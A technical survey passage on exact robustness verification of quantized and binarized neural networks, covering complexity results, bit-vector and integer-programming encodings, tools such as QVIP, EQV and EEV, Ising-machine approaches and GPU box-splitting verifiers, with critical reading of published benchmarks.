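### Proving that there is none

A "robust" verdict has no comparable certificate. Whether a network is robust on a given box is a question in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short certificate, because a counterexample proves the "no". It is also coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) states this for ReLU networks and notes that complete verifiers such as Marabou and αβ-CROWN solve this problem. The same holds for quantized networks, because asking whether a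 counterexample exists is NP-complete for them, and reversing the question of an NP-complete problem always gives a coNP-complete one.

Most theorists believe that NP and coNP are different classes. If they are right, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any format. A user can check a counterexample with one forward pass, but may have to either trust the verifier's "robust" verdict or repeat an exponentially long search to check it.

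An incomplete verifier avoids the exponential search by using a polynomial-time relaxation, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes.

### The claim that quantized networks are harder

Henzinger and colleagues argued that quantized networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones. Verifiers for quantized networks could handle only much smaller networks than verifiers for real-valued ones, and they attributed this only partly to limitations of the tools. They argued that the problem itself is harder because it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class PSPACE.

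PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and coNP and, most theorists believe, harder problems as well. One difference is how often a problem can switch between "for every" and "there is". Robustness needs only "for every allowed image". Searching for a backdoor means determining whether there is a trigger that works on every image. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that one version of this problem is one level above robustness. The standard hard problem in PSPACE, which Henzinger and colleagues translate into a network, allows any number of switches.

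If x₁ and x₂ can each be 0 or 1, the sentence "for every x₁ there is an x₂ that differs from it" is true. A table proves this by giving x₂ = 1 for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 for x₁ = 1. A sentence with k "for every" variables has 2ᵏ cases, so its tables can have 2ᵏ entries. The proof makes every neuron 2ᵏ bits wide, with one bit for each case.

In the example, k is 1 and the neurons are two bits wide. The neuron for x₁ always outputs 01, which means 0 in one case and 1 in the other. The neuron for x₂ outputs a table, such as 10, that the search can choose through the network's input. The property compares the two outputs bit by bit. They differ in both positions, so the result is 11, and a result of all ones means the sentence is true.

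Reversing the order gives "there is an x₂ that differs from every x₁". Now x₂ must be the same for both values of x₁, so the network copies the first input bit into both positions. The output is therefore 00 or 11. Comparing it with 01 bit by bit gives 01 or 10, never 11, so the sentence is false.

With 30 "for every" variables, each neuron would be more than a billion bits wide. The translation is still short because it gives the width in binary, where 2³⁰ has only 31 digits. Henzinger and colleagues note that their language for properties, which can combine the individual bits of several outputs, is more powerful than most practical properties require.

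### Why the claim does not cover an ordinary 8-bit classifier

Alsmann and colleagues write that there seems to be a widespread misunderstanding of this result, and they work out when it applies. They distinguish linear properties, which are inequalities between weighted sums, from bit-level properties like the one in the proof. They also distinguish a network that is already quantized from one whose weights are exact fractions and which comes with a separate instruction such as "run this with b bits". These are their results:

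| Network | Linear property | Bit-level property |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions throughout | NP-complete | not considered |
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Width supplied separately, fixed-point numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width supplied separately, floating-point numbers with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width supplied separately, any floating-point numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

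For a network that is already quantized, guess-and-check works with both kinds of property because an input value takes no more bits than one of the network's weights. If the bit width is instead given as a separate binary number, a single input value can be exponentially longer than the description of the whole problem, so just writing it down would take too long.

If the numbers are fixed-point, an algorithm still needs little memory. It processes all the numbers together, one bit position at a time, and stores little more than the carries. Floating-point numbers must be aligned before they are added, which may require storing an exponential number of bits. For general floating-point numbers, the only upper bound in the paper is NEXPTIME, the class of problems that can be solved by guessing and checking a certificate that may be exponentially long.

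The jump from NP to PSPACE requires both richer properties and a network that isn't already quantized. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the properties and not to quantization, but their own table shows that an already quantized network stays in NP even with bit-level properties. The table's entry for linear properties with a separate width is probably the least secure, because its short proof relies on a theorem about linear programs, which don't describe rounding.

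Checking an 8-bit classifier for robustness meets neither condition. The limits on the pixels are linear inequalities, and so is the requirement that class j beat the original class c, which is y_j ≥ y_c + 1, or y_j ≥ y_c if j wins ties. With ten classes, the verifier checks nine such requirements. The bit width isn't a free parameter either, because the network's file already stores every weight in 8 bits and every pixel also has 8 bits. The problem is therefore in NP by guess-and-check and NP-hard by the reduction from 3-SAT, like its real-valued counterpart.

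The similarly titled *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) proves PSPACE-completeness for linear properties without a huge bit width. But a graph neural network takes a whole graph as input, so the verifier also has to search over graphs, which can have exponentially many nodes, while an image classifier's input has a fixed number of pixels. Sälzer and colleagues also consider it reasonable to let the problem description grow in proportion to the bit width, because the computer has to hold all the bits in memory anyway.

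### What rounding does make harder

Problems in the same complexity class can differ greatly in how hard they are to solve in practice. The most successful methods for real-valued networks depend on linear programs, which can't be used when the network rounds its values.

A real-valued neuron that clips its output to a range has three linear pieces: flat at the bottom, sloped in the middle and flat at the top. If a verifier fixes the piece for every neuron, a single linear program covers all the inputs that fit this choice. An 8-bit neuron has up to 256 constant steps, so fixing the sloped part only rules out clipping and still leaves a staircase of up to 256 steps. Henzinger and colleagues say this is why methods based on linear programming become extremely inefficient on quantized networks.

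The previous section's example with scores 4h₁ + 1 and 4h₂ shows the difference. Both hidden neurons halve the same x, which runs from 4 to 7, and neither is clipped. Without rounding, both equal x/2, and a single linear program proves that the margin is exactly 1. With rounding, we can describe h₁ by the inequalities

2h₁ ≤ x ≤ 2h₁ + 1, where h₁ is a whole number,

and h₂ in the same way. If the verifier drops the requirement that h₁ and h₂ be whole numbers, it gets a linear program again, but one as loose as the linear formulas that already failed on this example. If it keeps the requirement, it has an integer linear program, and solving those is NP-complete in general. Its remaining option is to split the range of x into 4 to 5 and 6 to 7, where both neurons are constant.

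Splitting by cases quickly requires a lot of computation. A hundred clipped real-valued neurons have at most 3¹⁰⁰ combinations of pieces, or about 5·10⁴⁷. A hundred 8-bit neurons have up to 256¹⁰⁰ combinations of steps, or about 7·10²⁴⁰. Most combinations never occur, and good bounds rule out many more, but the verifier starts with far more combinations when the neurons are 8-bit.

Even if the verifier guesses every step correctly, it still has an integer program to solve. Fixing the outputs of the first hidden layer fixes everything after it, but the verifier must still check whether any image with whole-number pixels produces those outputs. If the inputs were real-valued, a linear program could check this.

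Coarse quantization doesn't always make exact verification harder. Fast solvers exist for binarized networks, whose neurons take only two values. It also helps that the box contains a finite number of images, because a search that keeps splitting it must eventually end at single images.

### A measured difference, and why it is weak evidence

Huang and colleagues checked the robustness of four small MNIST classifiers, two fully connected and two convolutional, before and after 8-bit quantization. For each radius they plotted the share of images proved robust and the share either proved robust or left undecided by the verifier. The gap between the two curves, which is the undecided share, was wider for the quantized networks. They conclude only that quantized networks might be harder to verify.

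Even this cautious conclusion has little support. The number of undecided images depends on the verifier as well as the problem, and Huang and colleagues don't state which verifier they used for the real-valued networks. If it was a mature one, the difference may come from years of engineering rather than from rounding. The samples were also small, with 100 images per network.

Difficulty also varied widely among the quantized networks. With 30 minutes per image at radius 12, the verifier left 37% of the images undecided on the classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, but 3% and 7% on the two convolutional classifiers.

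The paper's counts of changed verdicts raise another doubt. At radius 8, the classifier with one hidden layer was vulnerable on 9 of the 100 images after quantization. The appendix lists 9 images that went from safe to unsafe and 3 that went the other way. If these figures refer to the same 100 images, no image was vulnerable both before and after quantization. The same follows for one of the convolutional networks at radius 4, which had 8 vulnerable images after quantization, 8 changes to unsafe and 7 to safe.

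That would be surprising, because rounding to 8 bits usually changes the outputs only slightly, so an image that is easy to attack before quantization should usually remain so afterwards. The two versions may have been tested on different random samples of images, which could account for part of the difference between the curves. A fairer test would run the same search on both versions of each network, with the same images and time limit.

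## Exact checking with solvers on a CPU

The first exact verifiers for quantized networks translated the network, the box and the condition that another class wins into one large formula, then left the search to a general-purpose solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, the pixel values among them are a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the network is robust on the box.

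The formula can be expressed in machine words, whole numbers or true-or-false statements. Each version describes the network neuron by neuron, so one neuron is enough to show how each version works. The neuron from the previous sections has weights 2 and −1, bias 4, a divisor of 2 and an output range of 0 to 15. Around the input (3, 5) with ε = 1, its first input ranges from 2 to 4 and its second from 4 to 6.

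### Formulas over machine words

A bit-vector is a machine word of fixed width. Bit-vector formulas may use a processor's own operations, such as additions, shifts and comparisons, so the neuron's formula looks much like the code that runs on the chip:

s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 4

t = s shifted right by one bit

y = 0 if t < 0, 15 if t > 15, and t otherwise

Programs that solve such formulas are called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. Giacobbe and colleagues used one named Boolector, which first tries a fast local search for a solution. If that fails, it replaces every word with its individual bits and every operation with the logic circuit that computes it. It then passes the resulting long list of clauses about true and false values to a SAT solver.

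A modern SAT solver guesses the value of one variable, derives the values that follow from it and then guesses the next. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies which guesses caused it and adds a clause that forbids them from occurring together. To prove robustness, it has to continue until the clauses rule out every possible combination of values.

With about 50,000 weights, even a small image classifier produces a huge formula. Henzinger and colleagues simplified it in three ways.

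The first removes cases of the activation function that can't occur. In the example, interval bounds show that t lies between 1 and 4, so the formula can simply state y = t. (One line of the published rule is probably a misprint: it drops the clipping whenever the interval overlaps the output range, which is only safe if the whole interval lies inside it.)

The second makes each word as narrow as possible. For k-bit numbers and n inputs, the original formula reserved 2k + log₂ n + 1 bits for the sum, which is 10 bits for the example neuron. Interval bounds show that the sum lies between 2 and 8, so a 5-bit signed word is enough.

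The third reuses multiplications. If one neuron needs 3x and another needs 6x, the formula computes 3x once and shifts it left by one bit to get 6x. Such matches are common in quantized networks because an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values.

In 2020, Henzinger and colleagues tested the simplified formula on a 6-bit MNIST classifier with 52,650 parameters. They used a different set of just under 100 correctly classified images for each radius.

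| Radius | Solved with the original formula | Solved with the simplified formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

Half of the solved images took 5 seconds or less, but the average was 90 seconds, so a few hard images took up most of the total solving time. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits, 40.9% of images were solved at ε = 4.

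They then switched off one component at a time and repeated the MNIST test on all 391 images.

| Version | Images solved | Total time on solved images |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 318 | 7.9 hours |
| No reused multiplications | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| No narrow words | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| No interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 hours |
| No simplified activations | 88 | 83.2 hours |

Nearly all of the improvement came from interval analysis and simpler activations, which work together because the intervals show which cases can be removed. The other two simplifications added two or three images each. They may even do harm on their own, since the same SAT solver solved 115 images with the original formula, more than with the version that had everything except simplified activations. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that narrow words and reused multiplications create extra dependencies between words,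 which make Boolector's local search less effective.

Bit-vectors are the natural choice for questions about individual bits, or for networks that use operations such as masks or deliberate overflow, which are awkward to express otherwise. For ordinary robustness checks, whole-number inequalities have been much faster.

### Inequalities between whole numbers

An integer linear program can describe the same neuron. The weighted sum is already linear, so only rounding and clipping need work.

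Let v be the sum after scaling and t the nearest whole number. Then

t − 1/2 ≤ v < t + 1/2.

Solvers usually accept "at most" but not "less than", so Huang and colleagues subtract a small constant δ:

t − v ≤ 1/2 and v − t ≤ 1/2 − δ.

This loses nothing if δ is small enough, because v can only take certain values. In the example, v is half a whole number, so v − t is a multiple of 1/2. If v − t is less than 1/2, it is at most 0, so any δ up to 1/2 works.

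These inequalities round halves up, whereas PyTorch rounds them to the nearest even integer, so the model is not quite exact for ties. Ties should be rare with an arbitrary scale but are common when the scale is a power of two.

Clipping requires a choice between cases, which the program expresses with a switch b that is either 0 or 1. To set z to the larger of t and 0, it requires

z ≥ t, z ≥ 0, z ≤ t + B(1 − b) and z ≤ B·b,

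where B is a large constant. If b = 1, the third inequality becomes z ≤ t, so z equals t. If b = 0, the fourth becomes z ≤ 0, so z is 0. In each case the remaining inequality has no effect because B is so large. The upper limit of 15 works the same way, with a second switch. If interval bounds show that t lies between 1 and 4, the verifier can fix both switches in advance.

Bounds also allow a smaller B, which makes the program faster to solve and the result more reliable. Most integer programming solvers calculate in floating point and tolerate tiny errors. If a solver accepts b = 0.00001 as 0 and B is 100,000, z can be as large as 1 when it should be 0. SMT and SAT solvers don't have this problem because they calculate exactly on bits.

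In branch and bound, the solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear program. If the solution contains a fraction, such as t = 2.4, it splits the problem into one part with t ≤ 2 and another with t ≥ 3. It discards a part if the linear program has no solution there and keeps splitting the others.

### QVIP and the bit-vector tool

The first verifier to use integer programming for networks with several bits came from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*. It handles clipping and rounding together, with one switch for each possible output. The example neuron has 16 switches, v₀ to v₁₅, and the conditions

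v₀ + v₁ + … + v₁₅ = 1 and y = 0·v₀ + 1·v₁ + … + 15·v₁₅.

Two more inequalities ensure that the weighted sum fits the chosen output. An 8-bit neuron has up to 256 switches, although interval bounds usually remove many of them. In the example, only the switches for 1 to 4 remain.

Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with the bit-vector tool of Henzinger and colleagues on 6-bit MNIST networks. Both ran on a single thread, with two hours per image.

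| Radius | One hidden layer: bit-vectors | One hidden layer: QVIP | Two hidden layers: bit-vectors | Two hidden layers: QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 42% | 98% |
| 2 | 93.9% | 100% | 6.1% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 100% | 0% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 100% | 0% | 20.4% |

On images that both tools solved, QVIP was often hundreds of times faster. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the bit-vector formulas are slow to solve because they contain many if-then-else cases and represent numbers as separate bits.

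The table also raises a doubt about the earlier results. The network with one hidden layer is the one Henzinger and colleagues released, and the bit-vector tool's results on it match theirs to within one image at every radius. However, Henzinger and colleagues describe a network with two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons, and 52,650 is the correct number of parameters for that design. Zhang and colleagues list a single hidden layer of 64 neurons. If they are right, the 55.7% at ε = 4 was measured on an easier network than the original paper describes. The tool's poor results on the network with two hidden layers also suggest this, although Zhang and colleagues trained that network themselves.

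### EQV: two cheap attempts before the solver

Many images don't need an exact search, so Huang and colleagues' verifier, EQV, tries two other checks before calling the integer programming solver. It computes bounds, which may prove robustness, and runs a gradient attack, which may find a counterexample. If neither is conclusive, EQV passes the bounds to the solver to simplify the integer program.

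The attack starts from the original image and repeatedly changes every pixel in the direction that increases the network's loss, keeping the image inside the box. EQV takes seven steps of ε/7, just enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the box. As in training, it computes gradients with the straight-through estimator, which ignores rounding. It still includes rounding when computing the outputs. Leaving it out would be simpler, but the errors would build up from layer to layer.

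Huang and colleagues tested EQV on MNIST networks they had quantized with PyTorch. They used 100 images for each network and radius, and allowed 300 seconds per image. The table shows how many images each method ran out of time on, for networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Hidden layers | Radius | QVIP | Solver only | Solver with bounds | EQV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
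| 1 | 8 | 100 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 98 | 31 | 36 | 17 |
| 1 | 16 | 96 | 57 | 60 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 77 | 38 | 32 |
| 2 | 12 | 100 | 98 | 81 | 73 |
| 2 | 16 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 73 |

Bounds help most at small radii, where many images are robust and the intervals are narrow. The effect is clearest for a small convolutional network at radius 4, where the solver alone timed out on 94 of 100 images but solved all 100 with bounds. EQV took 205 seconds in total for the 100 images, while the solver alone took 28,235 seconds, with each timeout counted as only 300 seconds.

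At large radii the intervals are too wide to simplify much. On the network with one hidden layer, adding bounds increased the number of timeouts at radii 12 and 16. The attack helps at these radii because counterexamples become easier to find as the box grows. Adding the attack reduced the timeouts at radius 16 from 60 to 15.

The QVIP column is weaker evidence because QVIP supports only scales that are powers of two, so it could not check the PyTorch networks themselves. Huang and colleagues gave it networks of the same shape with somewhat different weights and arithmetic, and they present the comparison only as a reference. They conclude that QVIP's many switches slow it down, which is plausible, but the networks may matter more. Zhang and colleagues ran QVIP on an 8-bit MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. At radius 10 it solved all 95 images in an average of 0.79 seconds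 each, or about 75 seconds in total, so no image could have reached a limit of 300 seconds. In the test by Huang and colleagues, QVIP timed out on every image at radius 8 on a network of the same shape.

Zhang and colleagues used 28 threads, which may explain part of this difference. Training probably explains more, since they simulated rounding during training, whereas Huang and colleagues quantized their networks afterwards. Solver times from different papers are hardly comparable unless the weights are the same, so a faster result does not by itself show that one encoding is better.

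For 8-bit networks with PyTorch's scales, EQV's combination is the most suitable of these CPU methods. However, on a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, EQV timed out on 15 images at radius 4 and on 87 at radius 8.

### True-or-false formulas for binarized networks

In a binarized network, every activation is 0 or 1, and every weight is −1 or 1, or 0 where training has removed a connection. This leaves almost no arithmetic, so a SAT solver can work on the network directly.

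Take a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 1 that outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0.5. Since x₂ is 0 or 1, −x₂ equals (not x₂) − 1. The condition becomes

x₁ + (not x₂) + x₃ ≥ 1.5,

and because the left side is a whole number, it must be at least 2. The neuron therefore outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the statements "x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃" are true. Any neuron in the hidden layers turns into a counting rule of this kind.

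Ordinary SAT solvers only accept clauses, which are statements joined by "or", and translating a counting rule into clauses adds many extra variables. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, avoided this in their verifier, EEV, by modifying an existing solver, MiniSat, to handle counting rules directly. The modified solver tracks how many statements in each rule are already known to be true or false. In the example, two true statements are enough to conclude that the output is 1. If the output is known to be 0 and one statement is true, the other two must be false. The modified solver was between 1.35 and about 5,100 times faster on average than the other solvers they tested, depending on the network and the solver.

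Jia and Rinard also trained networks to suit the solver, partly by changing which weights training removes. The usual method removed 81% of the weights in a small convolutional network, but only 16% in the first layer, so that layer remained hard to analyse. They gave every weight a separate on-off mask, which training adjusts independently of the weight's sign. This removed 84% of the weights overall and 91% in the first layer. The average solving time on 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy hardly changed.

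For a larger network, they also penalised high thresholds in the counting rules. A rule that requires 3 true statements out of 300 is usually easier to settle than one that requires 150. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average threshold from 148 to 2.7 and the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. It fell more on CIFAR-10, from 53.9% to 35.2%.

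Jia and Rinard report that EEV was 338 to 2,441 times faster than exact verification of real-valued networks with the same architectures. These are some of their results, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Data and radius | EEV, time per image | Real-valued, time per image | EEV, certified accuracy | Real-valued, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1, small network | 0.016 s | 5.47 s | 89.3% | 94.3% |
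| MNIST, 0.1, large network | 0.11 s | 157 s | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3, small network | 0.015 s | 7.12 s | 66.4% | 80.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3, large network | 0.12 s | 204 s | 77.6% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, small network | 0.027 s | 66.1 s | 26.1% | 45.9% |

The ratios may be misleading for several reasons. Jia and Rinard copied the real-valued times from another paper instead of measuring them on their own machine. Much of that time went into preparing the problem rather than solving it. For the large MNIST network at radius 0.1, preparation took 156.7 of the 157 seconds, so a faster way of computing bounds would have removed most of the difference. The binarized networks also had lower certified accuracy in six of the eight comparisons in the paper.

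EEV's MNIST networks first round every pixel to a multiple of 0.61, which makes the search much smaller than it would be at the same radius without rounding. A black pixel that an attacker brightens by 0.3 still rounds to 0, so the attacker can't affect the background, which makes up most of an MNIST image. The rounding is a legitimate defence, and the proofs cover it.

SAT is the right choice for binarized networks trained in this way. Jia and Rinard note that earlier work found integer programs slower on them. Exact checking is also useful because gradient attacks are unreliable on these networks. On the small MNIST network at radius 0.3, accuracy under a 100-step attack was 80.7%, 14 points above the true robust accuracy.

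### Whether fewer bits make exact checking easier

EEV's speed might suggest that a network is easier to verify when its numbers have fewer bits. Henzinger and colleagues cite some direct support for this from Giacobbe and colleagues, who found that dropping the lowest bit of every variable halved the bit-vector solver's running time on average.

However, Jia and Rinard point out that earlier verifiers for binarized networks scaled even worse than those for real-valued ones. Binarization made their faster solver possible, but most of its speed came from training the network to suit it. On the large MNIST network with masks but no penalty on thresholds, the solver hit the one-hour time limit on 65% of the images.

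Results for 4 to 10 bits contradict the simple rule more directly. Zhang and colleagues trained MNIST networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons at four bit widths. QVIP solved these shares of the images within two hours:

| Bits | Radius 4 | Radius 10 | Radius 20 | Radius 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.9% | 32.7% | 75.0% | 89.1% |
| 6 | 24.5% | 10.2% | 29.8% | 74.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
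| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 8-bit and 10-bit networks were far easier to check up to radius 20, although their neurons have many more steps. They were also more robust. An image is hardest to check near the largest radius at which the network is still robust. At much smaller radii the bounds are tight enough for a quick proof, and at much larger ones counterexamples are plentiful. Radius 10 was probably near this limit for many images on the 4-bit and 6-bit networks but well below it on the others. By radius 30, the 4-bit network was easier to check than the 8-bit one.

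The two findings are compatible. Dropping a bit from a given formula reduces the solver's work, but training a new network with fewer bits can bring the radius that is hardest to verify closer to the one the user wants to check. A developer who chooses 4 bits to make verification easier may therefore make it harder.

### Why these solvers gain little from a GPU

A GPU is fast when thousands of threads perform the same operation on different numbers, as in the matrix multiplications that compute interval bounds. A SAT solver does little work of this kind. Each guess depends on the clauses the solver has just learned, and each deduction may trigger another that uses data elsewhere in memory. Trying thousands of guesses at once doesn't help much if the first contradiction would have ruled out most of them.

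Branch and bound is easier to divide because separate parts of the search can run at the same time. But solving the linear program in each part usually takes a long series of steps that depend on earlier ones, and the number of steps varies between parts. Threads that finish early have to wait or take on new work.

Experiments with many CPU threads suggest how much of the work can run in parallel. Huang and colleagues gave the solver and the bound computation 20 threads and gained less than 10%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 28 threads cut QVIP's total time from 993 to 48 seconds on 11 Fashion-MNIST images that the bit-vector tool could not solve, but raised it from 0.80 to 1.29 seconds on the 76 easier images. On the network with two hidden layers at radius 4, the threads only raised the share of problems solved from 20.4% to 24.5%. If 28 flexible CPU threads help so little on the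 hardest problems, thousands of simpler GPU threads are unlikely to do much better with the same algorithm.

A GPU could still run parts of the verification. For example, Huang and colleagues ran EQV's gradient attack on the CPU, but it consists of ordinary forward and backward passes. Moving it to a GPU would speed up the easy images, though the hard ones would still need the solver.

### Ising machines

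Some researchers want to replace the solver's hardware with an Ising machine, which consists of many coupled two-state elements called spins. The machine tends to settle into a low-energy combination of states, so the user sets the couplings to make low energy correspond to a solution. For example, to require that exactly one of two switches is on, the user adds the penalty (b₁ + b₂ − 1)², which is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it doesn't.

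The main constraint is the number of spins. Inequalities and every digit of a real number require extra spins. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) saves spins by numbering the pieces of an activation function in binary. An 8-bit neuron with 256 steps would then need 8 switches instead of the 256 in QVIP's encoding, and a network with 96 hidden neurons would need 768 instead of 24,576.

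They also divide the work between two machines, as Franco and colleagues proposed in 2022. The Ising machine selects a piece for every neuron, and a linear program on an ordinary computer checks whether any allowed input fits the selection. If none does, the computer returns a new constraint that excludes this combination and, ideally, many similar ones. Li and colleagues prove that such a conflict never needs to involve more neurons in a layer than the number of inputs plus one.

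They tested these constraints on a banknote classifier with 4 inputs and 24 hidden neurons, where total time fell from 40.8 to 3.04 seconds, but the test used the ordinary solver Gurobi in place of an Ising machine. The guarantee is also much weaker for images. With 784 pixels, it allows conflicts of up to 785 neurons, which is more than any hidden layer has in the fully connected networks above.

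The tests on real Ising hardware used a far smaller problem, classifying iris flowers. For a ReLU network, the machine found the same number of vulnerable inputs as an exact solver at all six radii. For a sigmoid network, the counts differed at only one radius, 52 against 53. The machine took 1.8 to 12 milliseconds per problem, while Gurobi solved the ordinary formulation in 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds. Even this tiny ReLU network needed 198 to 338 spins on average, depending on the radius.

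Another obstacle besides speed is that an Ising machine may settle into a combination whose energy is low but not the lowest, so its failure to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees require replacing the Ising machine with an exact solver or adding safeguards. Their main experiments use only real-valued networks, and they don't test the binary numbering on a quantized network, though it should suit the steps of an integer neuron particularly well.

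## Exact checking on a GPU by splitting the input region

Interval bounds are often inconclusive on a large box, but they tighten as the box shrinks, and they are exact on a box that holds a single image. Lechner and colleagues used this to build a complete verifier that cuts the box into smaller and smaller boxes until it can decide each one. It doesn't need a solver, so the whole search can run on a GPU.

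### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a stack of boxes that it still has to check. At the start, the stack holds only the full box around the image. The verifier then repeats these steps:

1. Take a box off the stack. If the stack is empty, return "robust".
2. Compute the interval bounds. If the lower limit of the original class's score is greater than the upper limit of every other score, discard the box and return to step 1.
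3. Otherwise, run a gradient attack inside the box. If it finds a counterexample, return "vulnerable".
4. Otherwise, cut the box in two along its widest side, put both parts on the stack and return to step 1.

Lechner and colleagues don't specify where to cut the side, but halfway is the obvious choice. Because pixel values are whole numbers, cutting a side from 4 to 7 in half gives 4 to 5 and 6 to 7, and no image lies in both parts.

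Splitting the box settles the earlier example in which the scores are h₁ + 1 and h₂ and both hidden neurons compute ⌊x/2⌋. On the full box, x from 4 to 7, the interval for the margin runs from 0 to 2, so the test fails. The attack finds no counterexample because none exists. After the cut, both neurons equal 2 on the first part and 3 on the second. The scores are therefore 3 and 2 on the first part and 4 and 3 on the second, and the bounds prove both parts at once. The same cut settles the version with scores 4h₁ + 1 and 4h₂, on which the linear formulas failed.

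The cuts don't always fall where the steps are. If x may go up to 9, the search looks like this:

| Box | First score | Second score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 9 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 4 | cut |
| 4 to 6 | 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 | cut |
| 4 to 5 | 3 | 2 | proved |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | proved |
| 7 to 9 | 4 to 5 | 3 to 4 | cut |
| 7 to 8 | 4 to 5 | 3 to 4 | cut |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | proved |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | proved |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | proved |

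Cutting between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8 would have taken five boxes instead of nine.

A "robust" verdict is correct because every image in the original box is in exactly one discarded box, and the bounds for that box rule out a change of class. A "vulnerable" verdict comes with an image that anyone can check with one forward pass. The attack has to run on the quantized network and return whole-number pixels, or the image it finds might not be an allowed input.

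### Why the search ends

To prove that the search always ends, Lechner and colleagues count the images in each box on the stack, square these numbers and add up the squares. Discarding a box removes its square from the sum. Cutting a box with a + b images into parts with a and b images replaces (a + b)² with a² + b², which is smaller by 2ab. The sum therefore falls every time the verifier processes a box. Since the sum is a whole number and can't fall below 0, the search must stop.

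The squares are necessary because a cut doesn't change the total number of images. In the example with x from 4 to 7, the sum of squares starts at 4² = 16 and falls to 2² + 2² = 8 after the cut. It then falls to 4 and to 0 as the verifier discards the two parts.

The proof gives little information about how long the search takes. A box containing N images can be split into at most N final boxes, so the verifier processes at most 2N − 1 boxes in total. For an MNIST image at ε = 1, N is more than 10²³⁵.

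### Ties

The proof assumes that the verifier can split every box that it has neither discarded nor refuted. A box that contains only one image can't be split, so the bounds or the attack must decide it. As printed, the algorithm leaves some ties undecided.

In the first section's example, classes A and B tie at (2, 5) and (2, 6), and the network is robust at (3, 5) if A has the lower index. If the search reaches the box that contains only (2, 5), the test fails because it requires A's score to be strictly greater than B's, and both are 1. The attack also fails, because the only image in the box belongs to class A. The search cannot split the box further because it contains only one image.

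If cutting such a box returns the same box twice, the stack grows without limit, and if it returns the same box and an empty one, the program loops forever. The verifier never gives a wrong answer, but it times out on an image that it should have proved robust. It may also miss a counterexample, because the tied image stays on top of the stack and the verifier never reaches the boxes below it.

The repair is to make the test follow the tie-breaking rule. For an original class c, the verifier should require

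l_c > u_j for every class j with a lower index than c, and

l_c ≥ u_j for every class j with a higher index.

On a single image, the lower and upper limits both equal the actual score, so this test succeeds exactly when the network assigns class c. If it fails, the image itself is a counterexample. Every box containing only one image therefore gets a verdict, which restores the termination proof. The repaired test can also save time on larger boxes. In the example with A and B, it proves the full box immediately, because A's lower limit and B's upper limit are both 1. A user who counts every tie as robust, as Giacobbe and colleagues do, needs "≥" for all classes.

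This problem is inferred from the printed pseudocode. The code that Lechner and colleagues released may treat ties differently, so it is worth testing on a small example with tied scores before relying on its completeness. The problem probably had little or no effect on their own results, because their lists of layers show no activation function after the last layer. The scores may therefore not be limited to 256 values, which would make ties rare.

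### Why the method can fail on real-valued networks

Suppose x can be any real number from 0 to 1, both classes have a score equal to x, and the first class wins ties, so the network always chooses the first class. If each score comes from its own neuron, the intervals for a box of width w put the margin between −w and w. Halving the box halves w, but w never reaches 0, so the search never ends, even with the repaired test. Lechner and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Mirman, Baader and Vechev that interval methods are incomplete for real-valued networks in general.

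If the first class always won by at least 0.001, the search would end once the boxes were narrower than that, after about a thousand cuts. If the margin can shrink to 0, the search may never end. The same problem occurs in control engineering, where a verifier may have to show that a measure of a system's distance from rest falls at every step. At rest the measure doesn't change, so a strict test can't succeed there. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore add a small tolerance to the condition in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

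If x may only be 0 or 1, one cut is enough. Each part then holds a single input, the margin is exactly 0, and the tie is resolved in favor of the first class. The search therefore ends because the inputs are whole numbers, not because the neurons round. A real-valued network that takes 8-bit pixels as input would have the same guarantee if the verifier computed its bounds exactly, although Lechner and colleagues contrast quantized networks with real-valued ones.

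### What the GPU contributes

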